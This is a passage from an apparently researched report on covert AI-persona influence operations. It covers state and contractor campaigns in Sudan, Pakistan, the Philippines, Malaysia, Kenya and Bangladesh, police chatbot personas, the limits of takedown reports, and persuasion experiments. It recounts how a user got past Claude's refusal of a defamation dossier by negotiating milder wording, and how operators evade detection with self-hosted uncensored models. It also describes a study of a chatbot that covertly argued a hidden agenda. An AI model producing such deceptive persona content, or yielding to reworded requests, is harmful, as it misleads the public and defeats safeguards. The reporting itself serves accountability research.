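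The testimony was a more ambitious deception. Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make the speeches seem to come from independent local witnesses, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. A UN audience would have seen two real people speaking and had no obvious reason to question who wrote the speeches.

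Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony or that the files reached their intended recipients. It rated the operation three on the Breakout Scale because the accounts ran on several platforms, and said a higher rating would need evidence of wide public attention or an effect on policy. The rating is a poor measure of the UN work, which was intended for a single room of diplomats.

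Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials and called it UAE-directed. The published evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The instruction file listed senior officials as the intended recipients, and the user prepared several documents for them. The user also funded the influencer network, which suggests a substantial budget. But a consultant hoping for a government contract might address unsolicited work to the same officials. Anthropic may well have account records that rule out this explanation, since it expressed much less confidence in several other cases. It has not said whether the user was an official or a contractor, so the case could belong in either of the first two grades.

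The UAE does not appear to have responded publicly to Anthropic's findings, though it has long denied backing the RSF. No one outside the company has independently confirmed the link to officials. Anthropic's accusation is more credible because the company had a financial reason to keep quiet. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi, the emirate that dominates the UAE, as a part-owner of Anthropic.

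### Fifty accounts that replied to strangers

An outside researcher had already found about 50 AI personas on X that took the UAE's side on Sudan (Jones, 2026, *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan*). The accounts, active mainly in the second half of 2025, blamed Sudan's army and the Muslim Brotherhood for the country's suffering and praised the UAE for its tolerance and humanitarian work. They posted in Arabic and English, often in reply to journalists, influencers and activists. Most of their posts were about harmless subjects such as sport, motor racing and AI.

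The personas were not very convincing, and many users accused them of being bots. Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University in Qatar, found several accounts repeating peculiar slogans, such as "Brotherhood's Butler", word for word. The accounts' names included Mansoor "DesertMosaic" Al Hosani. *Nobody Talks Like This*, Jones's first account of the network, describes how "Saleh Neuron Network" answered somebody from Somaliland by copying a Somali phrase from their post.

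The identical slogans are good evidence that one group ran the accounts. The evidence that AI wrote the posts is weaker, because it is mostly odd idioms and frequent long dashes, which some human writers also use. Over three months the network published about 30 original posts a day and received roughly 137,000 views, or around 50 per post.

These accounts were part of a wider effort in which Jones found over 27,000 fake accounts. In October 2025, the RSF captured the city of El Fasher, where UN investigators found "hallmarks of genocide". A network of about 19,000 accounts then became active, portraying the RSF as humanitarian and spreading hashtags about life returning to the city. Most of these were simple automated accounts that never interacted with anyone, although Jones thinks AI helped produce some of their content.

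Jones writes that such networks are hard to attribute definitively, and does not name the UAE government as the operator. The networks' messages match that government's interests, so they belong in the "aligned with a state" grade. X had removed most of the 50 reply accounts by the end of 2025, months before the #SudanIslamists posts, so they were probably not among the 300 Anthropic found. The same people could still have built both sets. A match between the slogans Jones collected and the text in Deadshot's sessions would be strong evidence of this, but nobody has published one.

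## Which governments have aimed AI personas at people in their own country?

The clearest evidence concerns China, Iran and Pakistan. Chinese police teams posted mostly on Chinese networks, and officials in Mashhad ran the Manjanegh "content factory" for Iranian readers. In Pakistan, Meta attributed a network of invented local journalists and activists to the military's public relations wing. In other countries, the published evidence leads only to a marketing firm, a software vendor or one unidentified operator.

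Domestic operations are harder to attribute than foreign ones because some of the most useful clues are missing. A login from Iran contradicts a columnist's claim to live in the United States, but a Kenyan who writes to other Kenyans about electricity prices looks like any other user, regardless of who is paying them.

Motive doesn't rule out many suspects either. When a president looks popular, the press office, the ruling party, ministers, donors and sincere supporters all gain, and the same people may work for several of them. An official can also pay for posts with party money, which makes it unclear whether the client is the government. Whoever the client is, they often hire a contractor to do the work.

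Foreign operators can also post abuse that looks local. In 2025 a TikTok account and a Facebook Page falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investments in her region, of appearing in a pornographic film. Shocked comments followed in English and Urdu. OpenAI found that ChatGPT users, probably in China, had generated 220 such comments, while the TikTok video displayed 199.

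| Country | Who ran the operation | Government client | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | The military's public relations wing | The military itself | No rating published |
| Philippines | Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company | Unknown | 2 |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | None confirmed | 2 |
| Kenya | One unidentified operator | No evidence of one | 1 |
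| Bangladesh | One man or woman in a rural district | None, the content favoured a party out of power | 3 |

### Pakistan's military

The Pakistani network centred on a blog called "The Balochistan Diaries", which had its own website and also posted on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Balochistan is a province with a long-running separatist insurgency. The personas had Balochi names (one of the supposed journalists was called Abbas Bugti), praised Balochi culture and posted Balochi flags, so their calls for national unity seemed to come from local people.

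Meta found that the operators used AI in most parts of the operation, including looking for people to target, writing posts and comments in English and Urdu, and developing the website. They also generated videos of photorealistic "journalists" conducting interviews. For profile pictures, they stole photographs of real people in regional dress, so some personas had a real person's face, an invented name and opinions written by a language model.

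The network had 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts when Meta removed it in late 2025. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages and about 5,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent around $3,000 on advertisements, which may have attracted some of those followers. Meta published no engagement figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the followers were real people in Balochistan or whether any of them changed their minds.

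This case belongs in the grade "run by officials", but the only basis for that is Meta's attribution. Meta named the Inter-Services Public Relations wing without publishing the evidence or stating how confident it was, although in the same report it attributed a Russian network to a Moscow news aggregator "with high confidence". The finding is more credible because the investigation began with information from another technology company, and because Meta had already reported a Pakistani network in 2019 that was aimed at the country's rivals.

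### "High Five" in the Philippines

OpenAI connected a group of ChatGPT users to Comm&Sense Inc and named their operation "High Five", partly after the five TikTok channels they ran. The users gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, especially ones involving President Ferdinand Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English or a mix of English and Tagalog. The comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona".

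The personas were much less developed than the Pakistani ones. The Facebook accounts typically had no friends. The TikTok commenters had posted no videos, followed nobody and had at most about ten followers. Anyone who checked such an account would see that it was fake, but few people check who wrote a ten-word comment.

The best evidence about a client comes from sales pitches that the users also wrote with ChatGPT. The pitches described the TikTok channels as promoting Marcos's agenda, and OpenAI thought the pitches were probably meant for a current client as well as future ones. OpenAI did not name the client, which could be the president's office, his party, a wealthy ally or a politician who simply disliked Duterte. The same users also produced ordinary commercial marketing. "Aligned with a state" is therefore the right grade, even though the contractor is known.

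The operators' thousands of comments had almost no visible effect. OpenAI found none with ten or more likes, shares or replies, and most had none. The operators wanted to flood the comment sections of Facebook news posts, but on one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN they generated only several hundred of about 23,000 comments. Their TikTok channels did better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and videos that drew from under 100 to over a million views. Those figures are hard to interpret because the operators might have faked the views as well as the comments. After the ban, they tried several times to return to ChatGPT.

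### A Turkish vendor in Malaysia

According to Anthropic, the Turkish company with the thousand fake X accounts used Claude to build a system for profiling and targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The system used census data, electoral data and millions of voter records, and it concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. It is unclear whether any voter received a message chosen this way.

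The company also ran "Malaysia Pulse", a fake news site. Its software took real Malaysian news articles, had an AI model rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. The site also carried items from Russian and Chinese state media, with the original outlets' names removed. That material is an odd choice for a Malaysian politician's campaign, and the company may have used it only because it was free.

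The operators also produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of these requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and continued working.

The dossiers, the artificial views requested for the prime minister and the contract sought from the communications regulator all suggest government involvement. But a vendor hoping for government business could have done all this at its own expense, as a demonstration. The company's documentation used marketing language, calling the product a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic describes the company as selling access to the platform but does not identify a buyer.

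If a Malaysian official did pay, hiring a firm in Istanbul had the side benefit of making the operation look like foreign interference, because the location data would point investigators to Turkey. The operation had little time to affect anyone, since the operators registered the news site's domain only on 10 May 2026. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread to genuine communities.

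### Kenya, Bangladesh and the Iranian protests

In Kenya, an operator ordered tweets in batches of 50. Many praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition alliance was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the organisation behind it.

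The operator also advertised shops, which suggests a hired marketer, and Kenyan agencies often pay local influencers to promote political messages. The client could have been the minister's staff, the party or a business with an interest in the tariff. The client gained very little, because the posts never spread beyond the fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

Pro-government content is poor evidence of a government's role, as a case from Bangladesh shows. One operator in Gaibandha District rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce invented news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents. The operator intended them for livestreams to rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded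 the operation, but the same videos would have looked like state propaganda if the party had still been in office.

Content gives even less away when it takes both sides, as IntelEye's did in Israel's election debate.

Iran is a weak case of a different kind. In late 2025 Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and Pages that mostly targeted Americans. Their personas included a political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist, each with several AI-generated photographs. The operators soon came back with hastily made accounts. One group of these posted almost only comments, trying to take over conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Meta traced the original network to individuals in Iran but did not name an employer or say which side the new comments took. The evidence supports only a country of origin, though the operators' quick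 switch from foreign politics to domestic unrest makes it more likely that they were following orders than acting on their own.

### Police personas in the United States

American police have bought AI personas for undercover work. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (April 2025) describes Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its personas are designed to talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Massive Blue's intended targets included drug and human traffickers, "college protesters", and "radicalized" political activists.

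The software first scans social media and other online channels for possible suspects, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, a highly critical article based on the same reporting. It then adopts a persona. One is a 25-year-old woman in Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic. Another is Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent, apparently meant to attract adults who seek out children. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* also lists escorts, money launderers and sextortionists among the personas, and says the personas have their own accounts and AI-generated profile pictures.

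Overwatch had not led to any known arrests as of summer 2024, 404 Media reported. Criminal Legal News found that the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had none to report after six months and nearly half a million dollars, though the department was following a lead in an arson case. When a member of the county's governing board asked how the programme worked, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets". Massive Blue's founder said that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and victims. That is a fair reason to hide the personas' names, but the company also refused to give the number of arrests, which would not expose anyone.

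In November 2024, Koebler asked the Texas Department of Public Safety for all its records on Massive Blue (Koebler, 2024, *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)*). The agency released some documents, and released others after the state's attorney general had ruled on them. The records include a sales presentation, which shows that Massive Blue pitched its product to the agency but not that the agency bought it. A similar request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, is marked "Rejected".

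The product was still in the news more than a year later, in August 2026, when WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) described a company offering AI personas to police departments across the country and discussed whether they threatened the constitutional right to free speech.

Police used invented protesters before they had AI. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes "Bob Smith", a fictional protester whose Facebook account the Memphis police used to connect with local activists. An officer had to write Bob Smith's messages, but a department with a language model could run many such personas at once, in languages that none of its officers speak.

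### Where undercover work meets persuasion

Overwatch's characters are undisclosed AI personas, but they are not part of an influence operation as long as they only gather evidence. An undercover officer deceives a suspect to obtain information or evidence. The deception usually involves few people, and a defence lawyer can challenge it in court if it leads to a prosecution. People who run influence operations want an audience to believe or do something, and they normally hope the deception will never come out.

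The distinction is difficult to maintain with protesters. A persona can hardly join a political group without expressing political views, and if it argues for a march or a riskier tactic, the police are secretly taking part in the debate. In a criminal investigation, the equivalent danger is entrapment, where the persona talks someone into an offence they would not otherwise have committed. People who suspect that a new member is police software may also say less or stay away, which would change the debate even if the persona never tried to persuade anyone. These are risks rather than documented events. Most of what the public knows about the protester persona comes from sales material, which cannot show whether the persona ever spoke to a real protester.

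Software for managing false identities works equally well for monitoring people and for persuading them, so the same company can supply both kinds of work. In February 2026, S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, drew attention to the city police department's use of Ntrepid, a company whose product lets officers create and monitor dozens of fake accounts. The group says the Defense Department has used the same company to watch social media abroad and spread pro-American propaganda. It does not say that the New York accounts use AI.

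Few rules limit American police to monitoring people online rather than interacting with them. According to Just Security, most departments place no restrictions on undercover accounts, and many let officers monitor people online without a clear reason, record-keeping or supervision. A long inquiry by the Brennan Center (2026) found broad monitoring of social media in Boston, without specific policies to prevent biased enforcement or improper surveillance of protected speech.

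Judges have had little constitutional basis for limiting police use of aliases on social media because people choose whether to join a platform and what to post there, according to the Knight Institute's *Ending the Social Media Surveillance Loophole*. The law is clearer when an agency punishes someone for protected speech, which violates the First Amendment. A protester who had only confided in an AI persona would have a much harder case, and would first have to find out that the police ran it.

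## How complete is the record in takedown reports?

Companies choose which cases to include in their takedown reports. Meta wrote in December 2025 that its report covered notable trends and investigations, not all of its security enforcement. Anthropic described the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, and said they were not typical misuse. Meta keeps a running count of the networks it has disrupted, but no major publisher seems to say how many cases it found and left out. So if one report has more Iranian cases than the last, Iranian operators may have been busier, or the company may have looked harder at Iran.

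AI companies could publish totals for influence operations. In its August 2026 report, Meta broke down about a month of flagged hacking requests to its own AI assistant, and nearly 92% of them involved code for attacking software flaws. No AI company appears to have published a similar breakdown for influence operations.

### Who publishes, and what they can see

| Company | What it publishes on influence operations | What it can see |
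|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several reports a year since 2024, some on a single operation | Prompts, uploaded files and account details on ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Reports in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026 | The same, on Claude |
| Meta | Two reports a year | Accounts, their connections and advertising payments |
| Google | A quarterly bulletin, usually a sentence or two per campaign | YouTube channels, advertisers, requests to its Gemini models |
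| Microsoft | Occasional reports, often around elections | Attacks on its customers, use of its AI services |
| TikTok | Lists of removed networks with their origin, target and size | Accounts and videos on TikTok |
| X | Enforcement totals, no regular reports on individual operations | Accounts and posts on X |

AI companies can see how an operation is prepared and platforms can see what it posts, so their accounts are most useful together. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI had the operators' prompts, while Meta could see that they had paid for advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Google runs both a chatbot and a video platform, so it could in principle follow an operation from start to finish, but its bulletin is too brief to show whether it does.

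Meta's reports have become less frequent. Its list of threat disruptions shows announcements of individual takedowns in 2019, monthly reports from early 2020 to early 2022, and then quarterly ones. In December 2025 the company moved to two reports a year, saying this would allow deeper analysis. The longer reports contain more about methods, but the public waits longer for them. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed Russian networks aimed at the country, but its report on them came out in August, after the vote.

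X is the biggest gap, because so many of the known personas posted there. From 2018 the company, then called Twitter, released archives of posts from state-linked networks, which outsiders could analyse. The releases stopped after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and in 2023 it ended free bulk access to its data. X still removes such accounts. When OpenAI investigated the Chinese accounts that claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, it found that X appeared to have already suspended a group of them independently. X may therefore know about many operations that nobody else has described.

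### How a case enters the record

Most published cases begin when a company detects the operation itself. Anthropic found at least six of the nine influence operations in its September report through its internal systems or investigations, and at least two after a tip.

AI companies' own investigations are more likely to catch some kinds of user than others. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so operators there have to use VPNs and often foreign phone numbers. Their access alone breaks the rules, which gives investigators a reason to look at them. A contractor in Virginia or Tel Aviv who pays with a company card gives no such reason. Careless users are also easier to catch, and those who name their employer or paste in a work report make the most complete cases.

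Tips can reveal users who would otherwise look harmless. For example, two chatbot invoices were tied to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers identified him from the email addresses, and that the subscriptions were basic, costing a little over €20 a month each. One invoice carried the name of a French embassy employee whom Politology's media had smeared. OpenAI matched the invoices to a group of accounts, some of them inactive, and suspended them.

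Those accounts had mostly translated and summarised press coverage of the country. As All Eyes on Wagner points out, such requests would hardly trigger a safeguard, and thousands of journalists and aid workers must make similar ones. Without the invoices, OpenAI might never have noticed the accounts. But tips come only from places where somebody is already investigating, and Russian activity in Africa has attracted several research groups. Companies also tip each other off. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI warned it about a user who kept returning. These warnings help companies catch people, but they also lead several companies to look at the same suspects.

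Leaks are the rarest way operations come to light, and the only one that regularly exposes budgets and clients. The GoLaxy files and the Politology documents contained information that no AI company could have seen in its logs. Leaks depend on an insider with a grievance or a moral objection, and a large organisation is more likely to have one than a three-person agency.

AI companies' detection also misses operations that host their own models, as CopyCop does. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports evidence that the network uses uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3. Recorded Future considered CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian operations. If it is the more capable operators who switch to hosting their own models, the cases in AI companies' reports will look increasingly amateurish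 compared with the operations the companies miss.

Counting cases across reports is also unreliable, because one operation can appear in several reports or under several names. The Burke Institute appears in both OpenAI's and Meta's reports. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* lists other names for Doppelganger and its side operations, including RRN, Matriochka, Overload and two Microsoft code names, Storm-1099 and Storm-1679. Counting each name as a separate operation would overstate the number of Russian operations.

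### Do American companies go easy on the United States and its allies?

Nearly all the main publishers of takedown reports are American, so it is natural to suspect that the reports leave out operations by democracies, and some of the publishers' language adds to that suspicion. In June 2026 OpenAI described its task as disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to coerce critics and interfere in democratic societies, which would not cover a democracy that ran fake accounts in another country.

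The published cases mostly contradict the charge where allies are concerned. OpenAI and Meta both exposed STOIC, the Israeli firm, and OpenAI exposed the marketing company that praised the president of the Philippines, a treaty ally. Anthropic accused officials of the UAE even though Abu Dhabi reportedly owns part of Anthropic. Meta's August report describes an Israeli for-hire network that spread anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia and aimed a few bots at New York's mayoral race. It also describes a network of 88 accounts, linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, that called for support for Ukraine's military. That network used language models to write articles and signed them with the names of invented journalists.

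Facebook was publishing takedown reports before AI text was common. Its 2019 reports covered networks from Britain, Israel and the UAE. In December 2020 it removed French and Russian networks that were competing for influence in Africa, and tied the French one to people associated with the French military.

The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns the US government. Meta did link the Pentagon-style accounts of 2022 to people associated with the American military. But no OpenAI or Anthropic report appears to attribute an influence operation to an American agency, and the cases in Meta's August 2026 report include no American network. Journalists and independent researchers uncovered the Pentagon's newer websites.

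The absence of American cases from AI companies' reports may have innocent explanations. Those websites seem to rely on paid advertising, which doesn't break a rule against fake accounts, and an agency that wanted AI-written personas could run an open-weight model itself. But The Intercept found that Twitter knowingly tolerated a US military network, so at least one company has made an exception for the US government. The public evidence doesn't show whether any AI company has done the same. The absence is therefore weak evidence that American agencies aren't using AI personas.

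### LKM: a contractor without a client

The case of the French advertising agency LKM shows what a company's evidence can and cannot establish. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on the agency's roughly 70 fake news sites. An investigator would need to establish three links to connect the sites to a government.

The first link, between the websites and a single operator, is the strongest because outsiders can check much of it. Someone in France registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the sites shared one hosting setup. Anthropic published a sample of the domains, the X accounts paired with them and the identifier that ties the sites together.

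The second link, from the operator to LKM, depends on Anthropic's statement that it traced the operation to LKM. Anthropic does not explain how. The obvious possibility is account and payment details, which a company would have good reasons not to publish.

The third link, from LKM to a client, is missing. Anthropic writes that the network changed its politics according to who was paying, but also says that Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the content. The first statement must therefore be an inference from the articles, which took different sides in different countries. The operators sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions. Selling to several clients would explain that, but so would trying to attract every kind of reader.

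The best clue points to the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Congolese page was the most shared in the network in its first weeks, and most of the fake personas then following the network's accounts had ties to the country. An X account that called itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of those accounts too. But the 318 articles about Congo were less than 4% of the total. A Congolese client could have paid for those articles while the rest made the sites look like real newspapers. Anthropic also found that the articles were written to raise the sites' search rankings, which is as useful for selling advertising or links as it is for propaganda.

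Contracts, invoices or bank transfers could show which of these explanations is right, and a French court could demand them. More analysis of the articles probably would not settle the question. RFI's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence* spread the story to African readers and correctly noted that the clients were unidentified, but it relied on Anthropic's report. Nobody appears to have published an independent investigation of LKM.

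### Outside checks that have grown

Companies rarely release prompts, which could expose private information and detection methods. They often release indicators, such as domains and account names. Meta posts its own on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Outsiders can use these indicators to check the publicly visible part of a case.

Reporters can do some of the checking with free tools. Fortune (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find that the Burke Institute's site had published nothing before October 2025, eight months after its registration. Its listed experts included two people who had died before the institute existed and a woman who did not know that the site was using her name until Fortune called. None of these facts comes from OpenAI, and they are hard to explain if the institute was a legitimate think tank, as it insisted.

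European governments have become more active. Viginum, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, identified 13 fake news sites that China's state broadcaster CGTN was running for foreign audiences. According to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*, Viginum built on work by Graphika, which had found 11 sites publishing AI-generated summaries and translations of CGTN's stories. The sites' posting schedule matched the broadcaster's to the minute, which is unusually good evidence of a state link. Investigators found this evidence without access to a chatbot's logs.

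Viginum has also corroborated an AI company's finding. AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that Viginum connected a covert campaign aimed at French speakers in Africa to African Initiative, a Russian news agency. OpenAI later said it had banned accounts from Russia that used its models to produce content for sites posing as African news media. Viginum's investigation started with the published posts, while OpenAI could examine the prompts.

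The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, has published annual reports on foreign information manipulation since 2023. Its 2025 report analysed 505 incidents and sorted media channels by their closeness to a state, from official outlets to channels only aligned with it. Reporting by government bodies also has gaps. France's Viginum, for example, was set up to protect the country from foreign interference, so it would have had no reason to expose the French network that Facebook removed in 2020.

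### Outside checks that have shrunk

Independent researchers have lost staff and access to data. In 2024, Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory, which co-wrote the study of the Pentagon's accounts. In August of that year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a system that fewer people can use. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data and keeping an inadequate advertising archive.

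The US government closed or cut several units that tracked foreign influence in 2025:

- In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her memo said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion.
- In the same month, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation.
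- In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit for exposing foreign propaganda. He said it had cost more than $50 million a year and had helped to silence Americans.
- In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant and accusing the previous administration of using it to justify censorship.

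James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, called its loss unilateral disarmament against Russia and China. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council disputed the claim that the intelligence centre was redundant, because it was meant to coordinate work that had been scattered across agencies.

The censorship complaint drew on a real grievance. The Global Engagement Center had funded a British group whose ratings of news sites angered American conservatives, although the State Department said the money was for work abroad. Banning such grants would have dealt with that problem without ending the work of exposing foreign networks.

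The closures also affect the companies' reports, because government tips used to prompt some investigations. In 2020 an FBI tip led Facebook to the fake news outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency. American agencies can also publish evidence that companies can't obtain, such as the warrant affidavits about Meliorator. Some officials are evidently still monitoring influence operations, since they described the agent-run campaigns to The New York Times in September 2026. But most of them were unnamed, and the public received a newspaper's summary rather than an affidavit.

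## Do AI personas reach and persuade people?

A persona reaches people when they see its material, and persuades them when they think or act differently as a result. Takedown reports contain some evidence about reach and almost none about persuasion, because neither an AI company nor a platform knows what a reader believed beforehand. Researchers have measured persuasion in experiments, but few of those experiments involved a fake account in a social media feed.

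### How far the operations spread

Anthropic used the Breakout Scale to rate eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. OpenAI used it to rate both operations it exposed in October, and scored the Iranian operation's articles and comments separately.

| Category | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenya | |
| 2 | French agency, Malaysia, MEK-linked network | Bogus Bylines (comments) |
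| 3 | Iranian institutions, Bangladesh, UAE | |
| 4 | Central African radio | Bogus Bylines (articles) |
| 5 | | Dark Clark |
| Not rated | Russian state-media desks | |

Six of Anthropic's eight ratings are twos or threes, but a three is only weak evidence that more people saw the material. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, though it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. It gave the Malaysian operation, which also ran on several platforms, a two because nothing spread to genuine communities.

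The only operation rated four had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The station had been on the air for years before Claude wrote scripts for it, so the rating mostly reflects its existing audience. The Russian state-media desks, which have no rating, also supplied established outlets, so they may well have reached more people than most of the rated operations.

Access to established sites' readers also explains OpenAI's higher ratings. NPR cites an NBC News finding that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian authors. The outlet has since removed their author pages. Another persona's work appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where anyone can post and staff don't check articles first, so its publication there doesn't show that the operators fooled an editor.

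Dark Clark's five came from its forged email to Peruvian schools. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. The politician might have said much the same without the hoax, because Poles and Ukrainians have argued about Bandera for decades.

OpenAI concluded that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. The ratings support that conclusion, but some may be low because of early bans rather than weak personas. AI companies often ban operators early, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

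### Why followers and views mislead

The Russian-origin "Stop News" operation had a YouTube channel with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts seems to have had more than four retweets. Views on the operation's TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300, which suggests that they had no loyal audience.

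A view may come from a bot, a paid advertisement, or a person scrolling past. Followers can also be fake, and real ones may never see a given post. Views and followers are easy to buy. The Turkish company, for example, requested a million artificial views.

Reactions from people with no connection to the operators are better evidence. Antoniuk reports that some of Dark Clark's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A ministry has little reason to deny a rumour that nobody has heard, so a denial shows that people noticed the claim, though they may not have believed it.

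### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of AI's persuasive ability. Across four experiments, 6,923 people talked with AI models or human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

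AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

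Operators of fake accounts lose little persuasiveness by lying, but a persona that leaves ten-word comments loses what made AI more persuasive than the experts. Even a slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, though, and an operator can run as many copies as they can get accounts for.

AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so the argument that best changes somebody's opinion may not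 get them to attend a protest.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To change votes, an influence operation would have to reach people close to the election or keep talking to them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model told to argue either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but an operator with an open-weight model would leave that instruction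 out.

Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments for the conspiracy had little effect on what they wrote, while arguments against it had a large effect. This result is more encouraging, because an operation with few real followers needs other people to repeat its false stories, and people who only half-believe a story may not repeat it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in most of these experiments knew that somebody was trying to change their minds, or could easily tell. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the hidden kind. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

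- The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

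The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. They tested an assistant with a hidden agenda that people were using for other things, which is fairly different from an invented person on X. A fake account can raise the subject itself, but its readers can leave even more easily and have no other reason to keep reading its posts.

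### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the most direct test of undisclosed AI personas, which few ethics committees would now approve, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. Users of the forum state an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Some of the researchers' accounts took on false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

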